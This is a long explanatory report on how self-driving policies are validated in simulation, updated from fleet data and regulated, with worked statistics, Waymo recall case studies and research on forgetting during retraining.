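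KE:SAI reports that its policy performs on par with the best comparable policy on each benchmark. The policy also beats Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two much larger NVIDIA models, in AlpaSim. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes an AlpaSim challenge that measures how long a policy can drive without causing a collision, leaving the road or having a similar incident. About 7 hours of KE:SAI's training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes, so its policy had trained on some of that simulator's images.

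KE:SAI's results show that one policy can do well on six benchmarks without special tuning, which makes it less likely that its scores depend on quirks of a single simulator. They do not show that policies would rank in the same order on each benchmark, because KE:SAI compares its policy with the best rival on each one, and that rival can change. Testing this would require running the same group of policies on all six. The benchmarks could also share an error. For example, if none of them models a wet road correctly, a policy that brakes too late in the rain could still rank first on all six.

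### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a crash, and its true probability of crashing is p per trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce one 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a crash, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the policy crashes less than about once in 333 trials. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of crash-free trials.

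Measuring a policy's rate of fatal crashes takes far more evidence, because they happen only a little more than once per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles, and two would raise it to 630 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation in 2016. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

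A fleet that drove 200 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate of 1.5 per 100 million, which is worse than the human average. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so miles driven with older software count fully only if the current version is at least as safe. Testing each version separately takes much longer. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous Driving?* (2026) quotes the head of world models at Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, as saying that each new version drives more than 700,000 km with a safety operator before it carries passengers. If no dangerous event occurs over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one per 233,000 km. Such a test is useful for finding common faults, but it would have to be almost 700 times longer to rule out a fatal-crash rate above one per 100 million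 miles.

Simulation appears to solve this problem, because ten billion simulated miles are affordable. If none of them contains a fatal crash, the simulated rate is below 0.03 per 100 million miles. The real rate, however, is

r = s + b

where s is the simulated rate and b is the simulator's error. More simulated miles reduce the uncertainty about s but leave b unchanged. If the simulator omits the situations that cause 0.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the policy can drive forever in simulation without revealing them. Measuring b directly would take hundreds of millions of real miles, which are exactly what the developer wanted to avoid.

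Crash risk is easier to estimate for one type of danger at a time. Suppose road data show that another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. An engineer simulates 30,000 such cut-ins, and the policy crashes in none of them. Its crash probability per cut-in is then below 1 in 10,000, which means fewer than one cut-in crash per 100 million miles. The 30,000 short simulations replace 300 million miles of driving. The engineer still has to show that the simulated cut-ins have realistic speeds, gaps and reactions, which a test track can help with. A complete safety case would also need a similar calculation for every other kind of danger.

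### Three Waymo recalls

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed three recalls concerning school buses, floods and roadworks. The filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, do not show whether Waymo had simulated these situations, though an outsider might expect a robotaxi company to simulate all of them.

#### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the arm retracts. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

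Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the path, which it had not done before.

Waymo traced the problem to an event on 22 September, which it found by monitoring its fleet. A car had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past the bus's stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. The company installed a corrected version on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before the formal recall. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

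The filing mentions "successful validation" of the correction but does not describe the validation or refer to simulation. NHTSA had opened an inquiry after a media report about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, the agency asked Waymo for all its tests and simulations related to such behaviour. The request does not show that Waymo had run any before the August release.

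The incidents continued after the correction, and by January 2026 Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin, Texas, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met with the Austin school district in December to review data on bus lights in different patterns and conditions. The company maintained that its software had improved and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers.

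The immediate cause of at least one later incident was a human remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked the assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A simulation of the driving policy alone would not have revealed this mistake.

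NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a news site's account of the regulator's filing, adds that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This does not prove that the fix made matters worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix may have been much longer. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters with stopped buses, which NHTSA requested in December. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and the inquiry has not reached a finding.

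#### Flooded roads

The second recall, dated 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. The company discovered this on 20 April, when an empty car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

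The car's perception software had detected the water, so better recognition alone might not have prevented the event. On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather controls and changes to its maps. These measures keep cars away from likely floods but do not change how a car responds to one. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

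This filing also does not mention simulation. In February 2026, two months before the event in San Antonio, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac generated by its world model. The company could therefore already generate images of floodwater, but the example does not show whether it had tested its driving policy on a flooded 40 mph road, or what the result was.

#### Closed freeway lanes

The third recall covers 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the vehicles could enter construction zones and continue at speed, either because the software did not recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

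The first six listed events happened in Phoenix, Arizona, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to conduct a recall.

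When Waymo first reported the recall to NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended filing of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

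Neither version of the filing mentions simulation, but the two groups of events show how narrow a correction can be. Waymo's measures after Phoenix concerned freeway closures, yet a month later its Bay Area cars entered closed lanes in a different way, through a gap between cones. Even an accurate simulated test of the Phoenix ramps might not have included such a gap.

### What European and UN rules require

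European and UN rules allow simulated tests as evidence but require the manufacturer to show that the simulation is credible. The EU's main rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, treat credibility as a combination of five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulation can represent and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces measured data
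- correctness of its data and algorithms
- usability, including the training of the people who run it
- fitness for the particular vehicle and the conditions in which it will operate

To use simulated wet-road braking as evidence, a developer would need to measure real stops at several speeds on surfaces with known grip, compare them with simulated stops, and state the remaining error. A realistic video of rain would not be enough. If the tests covered only thin films of water at up to 50 km/h, they would not show that the simulator is valid for standing water at 100 km/h. Under the rules, the manufacturer proposes measures and limits, and the approval authority judges whether they are adequate. The rules do not set one correlation that every simulator must reach.

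UN guidelines on testing automated driving also combine simulation with track tests, tests in real traffic, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. Each method makes up for a weakness in another. For instance, track tests can check the simulator's physics, and monitoring can reveal situations that the manufacturer left out. The UN's vehicle forum had planned a vote in June 2026 on a binding global regulation for automated driving, intended to build on the guidelines.

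### The developers' case and the critics' reply

Developers argue that they have no practical alternative to simulation. Waymo says its software drives billions of virtual miles and learns to handle complex situations long before it encounters them on public roads. Baidu's chief research architect, Wang Liang, gives examples that nobody could safely stage, such as a child running into the road or a pedestrian falling in the car's blind spot. Another argument is the amount of road testing that would otherwise be needed. Apollo Go operates in 28 cities, and Gasgoo notes that each new city requires another round of validation. If every city needed the full 700,000 km, a single software version would require almost 20 million km of supervised driving.

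Baidu also acknowledges that replayed traffic doesn't respond to the simulated car, and offers its own world model, Apollo World, as the solution. Responsive traffic removes this known error, but Baidu still has to show that the simulated traffic responds as real drivers would.

Many people in the field share the critics' doubts. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners and researchers, about 51% of follow-up responses raised the concern that simulators may miss real conditions such as changing light or sensor noise. About 30% of participants pointed to a lack of dynamic simulation. These figures reflect opinions, some of them from people who use the tools, and do not measure simulation error.

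The Waymo recalls have prompted a broader criticism in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site DoNews about why driving systems built with world models still have trouble with roadworks. Its author assumes that Waymo's training included construction zones and standing water, which the filings do not confirm. But the argument does not depend on that assumption. It is that familiar elements such as speed, traffic and temporary signs can combine in ways that nobody simulated, so real roads will continue to produce new failures.

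Critics and developers disagree less about whether simulation can find faults than about whether it can prove there are none. When a policy crashes in simulation, engineers can replay the event, check whether the simulator caused it and correct the policy if not. A million simulated drives without a crash are harder to interpret, because the simulator may leave out dangers that exist on real roads. DoNews recommends turning each real failure into a family of simulated tests. Waymo could, for example, recreate the Bay Area roadworks in simulation with different speeds and cone positions and test every new release on them. That would guard against a repeat, but Waymo had the material for these tests only after seven cars had driven between the cones.

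## How driving systems keep learning after release

Once a developer has cars on public roads, it can record situations that its simulator left out, such as the gap between the cones in Waymo's Bay Area roadworks. Using a recording to improve the driving system usually takes several stages, most of which happen away from the car.

### From a recorded event to a new version

A car's sensors produce far more data than the car can upload, so it sends only selected pieces. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* describes two kinds of camera recording. A safety-event clip lasts up to 30 seconds and follows a collision, an airbag deployment or a rider's use of the emergency stop. Fleet-learning clips, which Tesla does not link to a rider's account, help the software recognise things like lane lines and traffic lights. According to its *Customer Privacy Notice*, Tesla needs the owner's consent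 to collect these clips from privately owned cars.

Tesla's engineers can also request recordings of particular objects or driving behaviour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*. The car normally uploads them over Wi-Fi and then deletes its own copy. After a crash, it also tries the mobile network. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* warns that the data may not capture an entire event. If a clip begins when the car is already 20 m from an obstacle, engineers cannot use it to determine when the car should have started to brake.

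Selecting which data to collect matters because fleets produce so much of it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in 2025 that the company's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours, Teslarati reported. A Tesla patent application, which Electrek published, describes one way to filter this data. A small classifier in the car calculates a score from features inside the neural network, and the score determines whether the car sends the sensor data.

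A filter that chooses which clips to upload can be accurate and still select mostly useless ones. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a real problem, and the filter catches 90% of those but also selects 1% of the ordinary clips. Out of a million clips, it uploads 90 that show real problems and about 10,000 that don't. It also misses ten real problems, which the developer may never discover.

Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic (separate from the critic network in PPO) to search its driving logs for poor driving, including uncomfortable braking. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities. The Critic, the simulator and the driving policy all derive from the same large model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but they may share the same errors. If that model underestimates how slippery a road is, the policy may brake too late and the Critic may not flag the mistake.

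The next stage is to label or reconstruct the event. Waymo uses automatic labelling software that, unlike the software in the car, can also use what happened later. A dark shape 80 m away may be hard to identify at first but obvious two seconds later, and the labelling software can then apply the right label to the earlier images. Engineers can also rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary it.

Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and trains on them. The company used to train heavily on human driving, but it now has far more data from driverless trips. A policy that only imitated those trips would repeat its own behaviour, so the alternatives are essential. In its accounts, Waymo does not explain how it produces them or how it mixes them with older data.

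The retrained policy goes through simulated regression tests, which check whether anything that used to work now works less well. Waymo tests the improvements in its simulator, and the Critic checks the results. The company does not publish the number of test scenes, the pass marks or how often a new version fails.

A developer can also run the new version in cars that a person or an older version is driving, so that it calculates what it would do but does not control the car. Tesla called this "shadow mode" in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles covering 2016–17, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing software this way. Waymo's descriptions of its update cycle do not mention such a stage.

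Silent comparison uses real traffic, but it is still an open-loop test. Suppose the released version starts braking 45 m from a stopped car and the new one would have waited until 38 m. The comparison reveals the disagreement, but the car has already slowed down by 38 m, so the test doesn't show whether the new version could have stopped from the car's original speed.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands to a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Waymo set these criteria itself, and its own committees judge whether the software meets them. After release, the company checks whether the cars perform as well as it assumed when it approved them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

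A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. If 100 cars each drive 300 km a day for a week without a serious incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of serious incidents of one per 70,000 km. That is enough driving to catch a common fault but not a rare one. Waymo's recall filings show that two of its corrections took about two weeks to reach every affected car, but not whether Waymo deliberately started with a small group.

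### What different kinds of data teach

Recordings of ordinary human driving show how people behave in common situations, including local habits that are hard to specify in a reward function. However, they contain few examples of drivers recovering from mistakes.

Hard braking is easy to detect but ambiguous. A car might brake at 6 m/s² because the policy reacted late to a stationary lorry, which is a fault, or because a child ran into the road, in which case the stop may be excellent driving. A developer that penalised every hard stop would also penalise those that prevented crashes. Engineers can separate the two cases by replaying the few seconds before the stop in simulation and checking whether the policy had enough information to brake earlier.

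Passengers can report things a crash detector would miss, such as nausea or a frightening gap. However, they may complain about a necessary emergency stop and fail to notice that the car nearly hit a cyclist. Complaints also rarely identify the exact moment of the error. Waymo says rider feedback helps it find where its driving could improve. In its privacy notice, Tesla lists ratings and feedback under customer support, but also says it uses data from early riders to improve the service. Neither company says how much weight it gives complaints in training.

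Crashes are the clearest evidence that something went wrong, but they are too rare to be the only training data. The developer also needs a simulator or a human expert to work out what the car should have done.

### How a takeover becomes a training signal

Wayve (2019) described using recordings of safety drivers taking control as training data, with the intervention as negative reinforcement, which makes the preceding actions less likely, and the driver's correction as an example to imitate. Like the expert's answers in DAgger, the correction shows what to do in a situation that the policy's own actions led to.

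Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used takeovers in the simplest way. (KE:SAI's 2026 report has the same title but describes different work.) The policy earned a reward proportional to its speed at every step, and a takeover ended the drive. If the car travels at a constant speed v and the takeover comes k steps later, the discounted reward is

V = v(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

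compared with v/(1 − γ) if nobody intervenes. The takeover therefore removes a fraction γᵏ of the value. With their discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps per second, that is 59% when the takeover is half a second away, 12% at two seconds and 4% at three. The policy mostly learns to change what it did just before the takeover. If the real mistake was entering a bend too fast three seconds earlier, the signal is weak.

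A driver's correction may come late. At 15 m/s, if the driver hesitates for one second, the car travels another 15 m. A policy that copied only the correction would learn to brake where the driver intervened, which may be well past where it should have started braking.

Some takeovers have nothing to do with the policy's driving. Kendall and colleagues sometimes had to stop because another driver wanted to use the road. Their system had an "undo" command that discarded the drive and restored the policy's earlier parameters. In a large fleet, a person or program has to judge whether each takeover was related to the policy's driving, or the policy will learn from irrelevant ones.

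The absence of a takeover is weaker evidence of safe driving than it seems. Suppose the policy drives at 60 km/h where it can see only 30 m of road ahead, and the brakes act half a second after an obstacle appears. The car can stop within 26 m on a dry road (friction coefficient μ = 0.8) but would need about 44 m on a wet one (μ = 0.4). A safety driver could supervise this policy through a dry summer without intervening, and training that treated every kilometre without a takeover as good driving would reinforce a speed that is dangerous in the rain.

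Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over. A nervous driver may intervene before the policy can correct itself, while a trusting one may tolerate several close calls. As the policy improves, takeovers become rarer and the training signal weakens, as Kendall and colleagues noted. A driverless fleet has no such takeovers, so its developers have to find mistakes in other ways.

### Learning a new city from its map

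Developers usually adapt a policy to a new city by collecting driving data there. Wayve said that 500 hours of US data brought its system close to its UK performance (James, 2025, *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*). In *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), Wayve also reported driving in 90 cities without retraining. Both are company claims, and they don't show how much local data a car would need to drive without supervision.

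*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) proposes NOMAD, a method that takes a policy trained to imitate drivers in one city and continues training it by self-play on a map of another. It needs the new city's lane map, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers.

In the main experiment, the policy moved from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. A program placed vehicles and destinations on 3,200 sections of the Singapore map, in eight arrangements per section. The policy controlled every vehicle and earned 1 point for reaching its goal, with a penalty of 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. A KL penalty discouraged it from assigning low probability to actions that were likely under the Boston policy. Training took a billion steps and 72 GPU-hours.

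The team then tested the policies in recorded Singapore scenes, using the success rate and the realism score from Waymo's simulation challenge:

| Policy | Reached goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation in Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of best versions | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human paths | 88% | 0.806 |

The last row is below 100% because the simulator had to convert the human paths into its limited set of actions. Most of NOMAD's improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of drives to 0.9%, while those that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

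The map was important, because the policy improved much less in Singapore when the team did the extra self-play in Boston instead. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to self-play on the Singapore map gave only a modest further gain, which suggests that the map and self-play can replace much of what local recordings provide.

However, the local recordings consisted of 3,200 nine-second scenes, or eight hours of driving, compared with the 500 hours in Wayve's example, so the experiment does not show that a map is better than the amount of data a company would normally collect. In the main tests, the policy controlled all the moving vehicles, so it did not have to deal with unfamiliar drivers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps do not capture local driving culture, that their simulator simplifies perception and vehicle physics, and that the results do not show that the policy is ready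 for real roads.

NOMAD still updates the policy offline. It changes where the training scenes come from, but the developer can test the finished policy before any car uses it.

### Learning in the car

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues at Wayve put a computer and one forward-facing camera in a Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, and taught it to follow a lane on a 250 m private road. The driving policy was a neural network that started with random parameters. During training, the program added noise to its steering and speed commands so that it would try different actions, and a safety driver took over when the car left its lane and could not recover. While the driver repositioned the car, the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy's parameters.

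The team tested one version that learned directly from camera images and another that used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers:

| Policy | Training drives | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from full images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

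The better version completed the road after training on less than its full length. This was an impressive demonstration of how quickly a car can learn, but the task was very simple. The policy had no traffic to handle, and drives ended automatically above 10 km/h. Training and testing used the same road, and the paper reports only the best result for each method. The team had also chosen the training settings in a simulator.

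Wayve then moved towards learning from recorded driving. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a later model used less than 40 hours of data from employees driving around Cambridge. It could drive around the block and respond to traffic lights.

#### A teacher that can take control

A safety driver cannot supervise every car indefinitely. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) replaces the driver with a physics-based controller. The system has a student, which learns by trial and error while the machine operates, and a teacher, which is responsible only for safety. A trigger switches control between them.

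The designer sets safe limits on quantities such as position or speed, then sets tighter limits inside them. For example, if a car had to stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane, the inner limit might be 0.6 m. The student drives while the car is within the inner limits. When the car reaches one, the teacher takes over and steers it back, using a model of the vehicle that it updates from the latest sensor data. The gap between the inner and outer limits gives the teacher time to respond.

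The student also learns from the teacher's corrections. The system stores them separately from the student's own experience and uses more of them when the machine is close to its limits. For each batch of L examples, the number that come from the teacher is

n = min(L, ⌈L(ρ₁V + ρ₂)⌉)

where V is 0 at the centre of the safe region and reaches 1 near its edge, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With L = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a machine at V = 0.5 learns from three of the teacher's examples and two of its own. This matters because dangerous situations would otherwise be a tiny part of the data.

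Mao and colleagues tested the method on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a cart-pole system, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They did not test it on a car. The real robot stayed within its safety limits even after kicks, pushes and sudden loads. After 20 training runs of 15 seconds each, they switched the teacher off to show that the student had learned to walk safely without it.

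The simulated robot crossed rough ground with patches of ice. Only two of the six methods, Real-DRL and the teacher on its own, reached all four waypoints without a fall or collision. Real-DRL took 45 seconds and the teacher 56, so the student had learned more than safe behaviour. But the paper reports only one outcome for each method, so it is unclear how reliable the difference is.

The teacher's task would be harder with a car. The safety guarantee assumes that errors in the teacher's physics model stay below a limit, and the system tries to detect and correct larger ones. But correcting the model does not give the tyres more grip. If the model assumes a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 and the teacher doesn't brake until a car travelling at 50 km/h is 12.3 m from an obstacle, the car cannot stop in time on a road where μ is 0.4. The safe limits would also have to depend on what pedestrians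 and other drivers might do next, which is much harder to predict than the angle of a pole.

### Estimating grip without changing the policy

A car can adapt to a slippery road without learning online. Suppose its policy chooses an action

a = π_θ(o, μ̂)

where o is the observation, μ̂ is an estimate of the friction coefficient and θ stands for the policy's parameters. When the road becomes wet, software in the car can lower μ̂ from 0.8 to 0.4, and the policy brakes earlier. θ stays the same. Zhou's controller, which updates its friction estimate while driving, works on a similar principle with programmed equations in place of a learned policy.

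The friction estimate μ̂ may be wrong, but its effects are easier to test than those of online learning. Before release, engineers can check how the car brakes across the full range of μ̂, from 0.1 to 1.0. They cannot do the same for online learning, which might adjust millions of parameters in combinations nobody has tried. Changing these parameters, θ, can also affect situations that have nothing to do with friction.

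A network with fixed parameters can also learn from earlier drives how a car behaves on different surfaces. In 2019, researchers at Stanford trained one on 200,000 trajectories from a physics model and on data from a racetrack and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle. The network uses recent manoeuvres, so an engineer does not have to enter the friction into the controller in advance.

Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* reports that the network drove a Volkswagen GTI at the limits of grip on a racetrack about as well as a physics-based controller did. In simulation, the network did better than the physics-based controller on both high and low friction, and particularly well when the two were mixed. The real car was tested on the racetrack, so the evidence for better control on slippery surfaces comes from simulation. The researchers also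 found that the network did poorly in conditions outside its experience, so a network trained on asphalt and ice may still need new data for gravel or deep water.

### Whether commercial cars learn while driving

Company documents describe offline updates, as in Waymo's update cycle, although companies often say their cars are constantly learning. According to Tesla's notices, its cars send recordings to the company and receive software updates over the air. Wayve's 2018 experiment was an exception, but the company's later accounts describe models trained on collected data.

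None of these documents describes a commercial system that changes its driving policy's parameters in the car. For Waymo, which explains its update cycle in some detail, this is reasonably strong evidence that its cars do not do so. The evidence is weaker for Tesla, because a company can write a privacy notice without explaining how training works. Neither company publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that two cars with the same software version have identical parameters.

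### Rules on updates and learning in use

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing updates. They must record what each update changes and assess whether it affects a function that the vehicle's approval covers. If the update affects the approval, they must ask the authority to extend it or grant a new one. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

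The regulation defines an update as a package that moves software to a new version, including any changes to its configuration parameters. An offline update to a driving policy fits this definition, but online learning produces no such package. The regulation has no special procedure for approving a policy that keeps changing itself.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later learning. Most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles under EU type-approval law, but the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further vehicle rules. The EU's separate regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report safety problems.

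The United States does not require equivalent federal approval before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they can generally update the software without asking NHTSA first. If a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify the agency within five working days and provide a remedy, which can be another software update. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and states can add conditions through their permits.

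These duties would also apply to a defect that a car acquired by learning on the road, but the affected cars would be harder to find. Waymo could identify the cars in its school-bus recall by their software version. If every car had changed its own policy, the manufacturer might have to examine them one by one.

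## How further learning changes behaviour that passed in simulation

When a released car makes a new kind of mistake, the fault may have been in its software from the start, or a later update may have created it. Waymo has had recalls of both types. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It covers all of the company's fifth-generation software released before 7 November 2024, so it does not link the fault to any single update. The school-bus recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, because the fault did not appear in earlier versions.

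Engineers can check whether an update caused a fault by running the old and new versions in the same scene. If both fail, the fault existed before the update and driving on real roads exposed it. If only the new version fails, the update caused a regression. Outsiders usually cannot run this check. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars again in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. The June update had improved how the cars handle freeway closures. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a later version lost part of that improvement or whether the improvement never covered the new cases.

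A programming mistake in any software update can cause a regression. Retraining can also cause regressions in other ways, because it changes many parameters at once and no engineer reviews each change.

### A changed mix of data

Training favours the way of driving that works best on average across the data. If the mix of situations in the data changes, a different way of driving can become the best, even if every recording is accurate.

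The following wet-road example is constructed, and its numbers are invented for illustration. A policy approaches stationary traffic and plans to brake at either 3 or 5 m/s². It can detect that the road is wet but not how slippery it is. In simulation, the friction coefficient μ varies uniformly from 0.35 to 0.95. A stop fails if the tyres cannot provide the planned deceleration, so that the car overruns its stopping point. Braking at 5 m/s² needs a μ of at least 5/9.81 = 0.51, so the share of simulated stops that fail is

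(0.51 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35) ≈ 27%

Braking at 3 m/s² needs only 0.31, which every simulated road provides. In the data from the company's fleet, however, μ is below 0.51 in only 1% of wet stops. Suppose a failure costs 1 point and firm braking gains 0.02 points per stop because the car keeps its speed for longer:

| Data | Gain from firm braking | Average cost of failures | Net effect per stop |
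|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| Fleet | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

Training in simulation favours gentle braking on wet roads, while fine-tuning on fleet data favours firm braking. The reward and the physics are the same in both cases, but gentle braking is favoured only when slippery roads make up more than 2% of wet stops. If the fine-tuned car brakes from 50 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it plans to stop in 19.3 m but needs 24.6 m.

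Fleet data can also under-represent danger when a company keeps its cars out of hazardous conditions. Waymo has paused its service in several southern US states during flash floods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026), so its fleet records little driving on the wettest roads. Dangerous encounters are rare in any case. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts them at less than 0.03% of real driving time, or about one second per hour.

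In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the mix matters. They continued training two published planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving scenes from nuPlan, one group after another. They then ran each planner in closed loop in 56 scenes of 20 seconds and compared its score, from 0 to 1, with its score before the updates.

In one series of updates, a team trained Diffusion Planner on seven groups of recordings, one group at a time, and its score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. Nearly all of that drop, 0.468, came from the last group, labelled "stationary". When the team shuffled the same recordings together and trained on them all at once, the final score was 0.822, so most of the drop probably came from training on one group at a time.

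The group's label explains little, because in five of the seven groups fewer than 5% of the training samples matched the label. The training method may also have contributed, because Diffusion Planner's original parameters are a running average over many training steps, which makes them more stable, and the updates did not use such averaging. The experiment is good evidence that an unbalanced update can ruin a planner, but it does not test the wet-road case, because both planners had originally learned from recordings instead of in a simulator.

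### Forgetting rare skills

In the wet-road example, the new data favours the new behaviour, but a policy can also lose a skill that the new data does not cover. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for different situations, so an adjustment that improves motorway driving can also change how the car reacts to a fallen branch. If the new recordings contain no branches, nothing in the training corrects the change.

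Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, studied vision-language models fine-tuned for driving. Developers use these models because the models have learned about many unusual objects from general data. The team showed each model 1,000 images of rare scenes and asked it to name the objects that a driver should notice. Another language model scored each object as clearly perceived, vaguely perceived or missed.

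One driving model, RecogDrive, overlooked kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result. Retraining all the parameters caused severe forgetting. Training only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, caused less forgetting but gave worse results on the driving tasks. Models fine-tuned on one dataset also forgot more than models fine-tuned on an equally large mixture from many sources.

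The scores measure what a model writes about an image, which is only indirect evidence of how it would drive. A planner might steer around a rock without naming it. The judging model also came from the same family as the model that drafted the correct answers, although people checked those answers.

In *MindDrive* (2025), further training made the driving itself worse, even though the task and the reward stayed the same. The system learns first by imitation, then by trial and error in simulation. With two passes of trial-and-error training, it completed 55.09% of its test routes successfully, but with more passes the rate fell to 45.12%. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting, as the policy overfitted to its recent experience.

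### Rewards and labels that stand in for safety

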